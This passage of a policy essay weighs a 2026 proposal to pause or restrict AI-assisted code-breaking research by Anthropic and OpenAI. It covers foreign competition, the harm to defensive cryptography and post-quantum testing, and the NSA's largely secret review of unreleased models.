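Altman called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue". His support carries some weight because OpenAI would be one of the companies restricted. But a rule that bound every American competitor would put OpenAI at little disadvantage to them. He was also defending control over encryption as an exception, not control over AI research in general.

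### The argument that others will find the same weaknesses

Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign AI companies would remain free to do research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said in Geo News. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, argued in *Fortune* that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI repeated her point in their joint statement, which looks like a polite objection to the agency's request.

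The companies' experience supports this argument. Two of them found weaknesses separately within a few months, and a third was making progress too. They have not said whether they found the same weaknesses, and all three are American and have similar resources. But the best Chinese laboratories could probably do something similar once their models were good enough.

The announcements may also have helped foreign laboratories start looking. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had received a briefing, and told people to worry about anything that uses RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, another common system. Tsai reproduces his post alongside the NSA's warning. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) says the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a version used in online finance.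 A foreign laboratory now knows there is something to find and has some idea where to look. Officials could hardly have avoided this, because people need to be told a cipher is weak before they will replace it.

One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Two months would be about two thirds of that lead. But the estimates that cover cyber capabilities put the lead at four to seven months, and a pause in one use of the models does not stop companies from improving them. A company that resumed with a better model might make up the lost searching in a few weeks, though it could not so easily make up the time that defenders lost.

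### The argument that the pause weakens defence

Castro, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that limits on finding weaknesses could leave American consumers, businesses and the government itself more exposed. Geller (2026) reported in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that industry leaders and independent experts made similar objections.

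This argument is strongest for the new ciphers. The government is urging everyone to move to post-quantum cryptography as fast as possible, so the new ciphers need to be sound. Cryptographers trust a cipher only after many people have tried and failed to break it. HAWK, a post-quantum scheme, failed after two years of expert review. Researchers broke another candidate, SIKE, in an hour on a laptop. NIST's chosen standards have had far more scrutiny, but Castro notes that Anthropic's lattice research has raised questions about the safety margins of some related approaches. If the pause covers such research, it has stopped some of the best available testing of the new ciphers just as people are rushing to install them.

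A clearance rule would also reduce the number of people who can check results. Anthropic reported in July that checking the model's results had taken most of its researchers' time, and predicted that human reviewers would become the bottleneck in academic cryptography. Its staff spent several hundred hours learning enough to validate the AES attack and write it up. Having more cryptographers, including many who work at universities or abroad, could shorten that process. According to Democracy Now!, the agency's directive would cut off academic researchers' access to AI tools for encryption research and leave the work to people the agency had approved.

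AI companies employ foreign experts all over the world. Under the proposed rules, the companies would have to seek exemptions or restrict key research to American staff. One of Reuters' sources said that some foreign cryptographers might be barred from reading their own work once officials classified it. A physicist without a clearance could already face this under the Atomic Energy Act, but American companies now rely on foreign cryptographers, some of whom might respond by moving to a foreign competitor.

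Castro also recalls a case that makes it harder to trust the NSA with a first look. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed that the agency had secretly worked to undermine cryptographic protections, including by influencing a NIST standard for generating keys. NIST later withdrew the standard. Because the NSA also breaks codes, it might rather exploit a weakness than have everyone fix it.

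In this case the agency chose to warn people, and VandeHei writes that it did so sooner than even the companies had expected. That is reassuring, but two companies already knew about the weaknesses and were pressing for quick action, so the agency could not have expected to keep them secret for long. It would have had more freedom to keep a weakness secret if only one company had found it and a rule had required that company to stay silent.

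### Regulation that the public cannot see

VandeHei compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". He reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and sometimes delays their release. He is unsure why the government hides this, but he calls the policy smart and proactive.

Some of the arrangement is public. The White House's June 2026 order on classified testing of AI models lets the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Senator Budd's office noted this in its *CAISI Letter* (2026) and argued that open findings benefit the whole research field. In August, Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said "We want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The programme is voluntary, and he did not say which companies had joined.

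Secrecy is clearly useful here, because if officials announced that they had held back a particular model for its code-breaking ability, they would be telling foreign spies which company to target. Secrecy also worked for a time. The discussions stayed private from the summer until the end of November, and the companies have still not revealed how they found the weaknesses.

But a company that agrees to an informal request to stop work has no order to appeal against, and if it later complains, officials can answer that it was free to refuse. An inventor under a secrecy order can petition against it and claim compensation, and the patent office publishes yearly counts of such orders. When Inman asked for legal controls in 1979, he proposed that the government should have to prove its case to a judge. It is unclear whether the 2026 proposals include any such protection.

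The companies are also poorly placed to protect the public's interest. Each has contracts, investigations or lawsuits that give it a reason to stay on good terms with the government, and a secret agreement lets it avoid an argument with its customers. The people who lose most have no part in the negotiations. They include cryptographers who can no longer use the best models, and organisations that might have learned sooner that their ciphers were weak.

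The government could be more open without telling attackers how to break a cipher. It could state which kinds of research it wants to restrict, how long a pause can last without a new decision, and how many models it has delayed.
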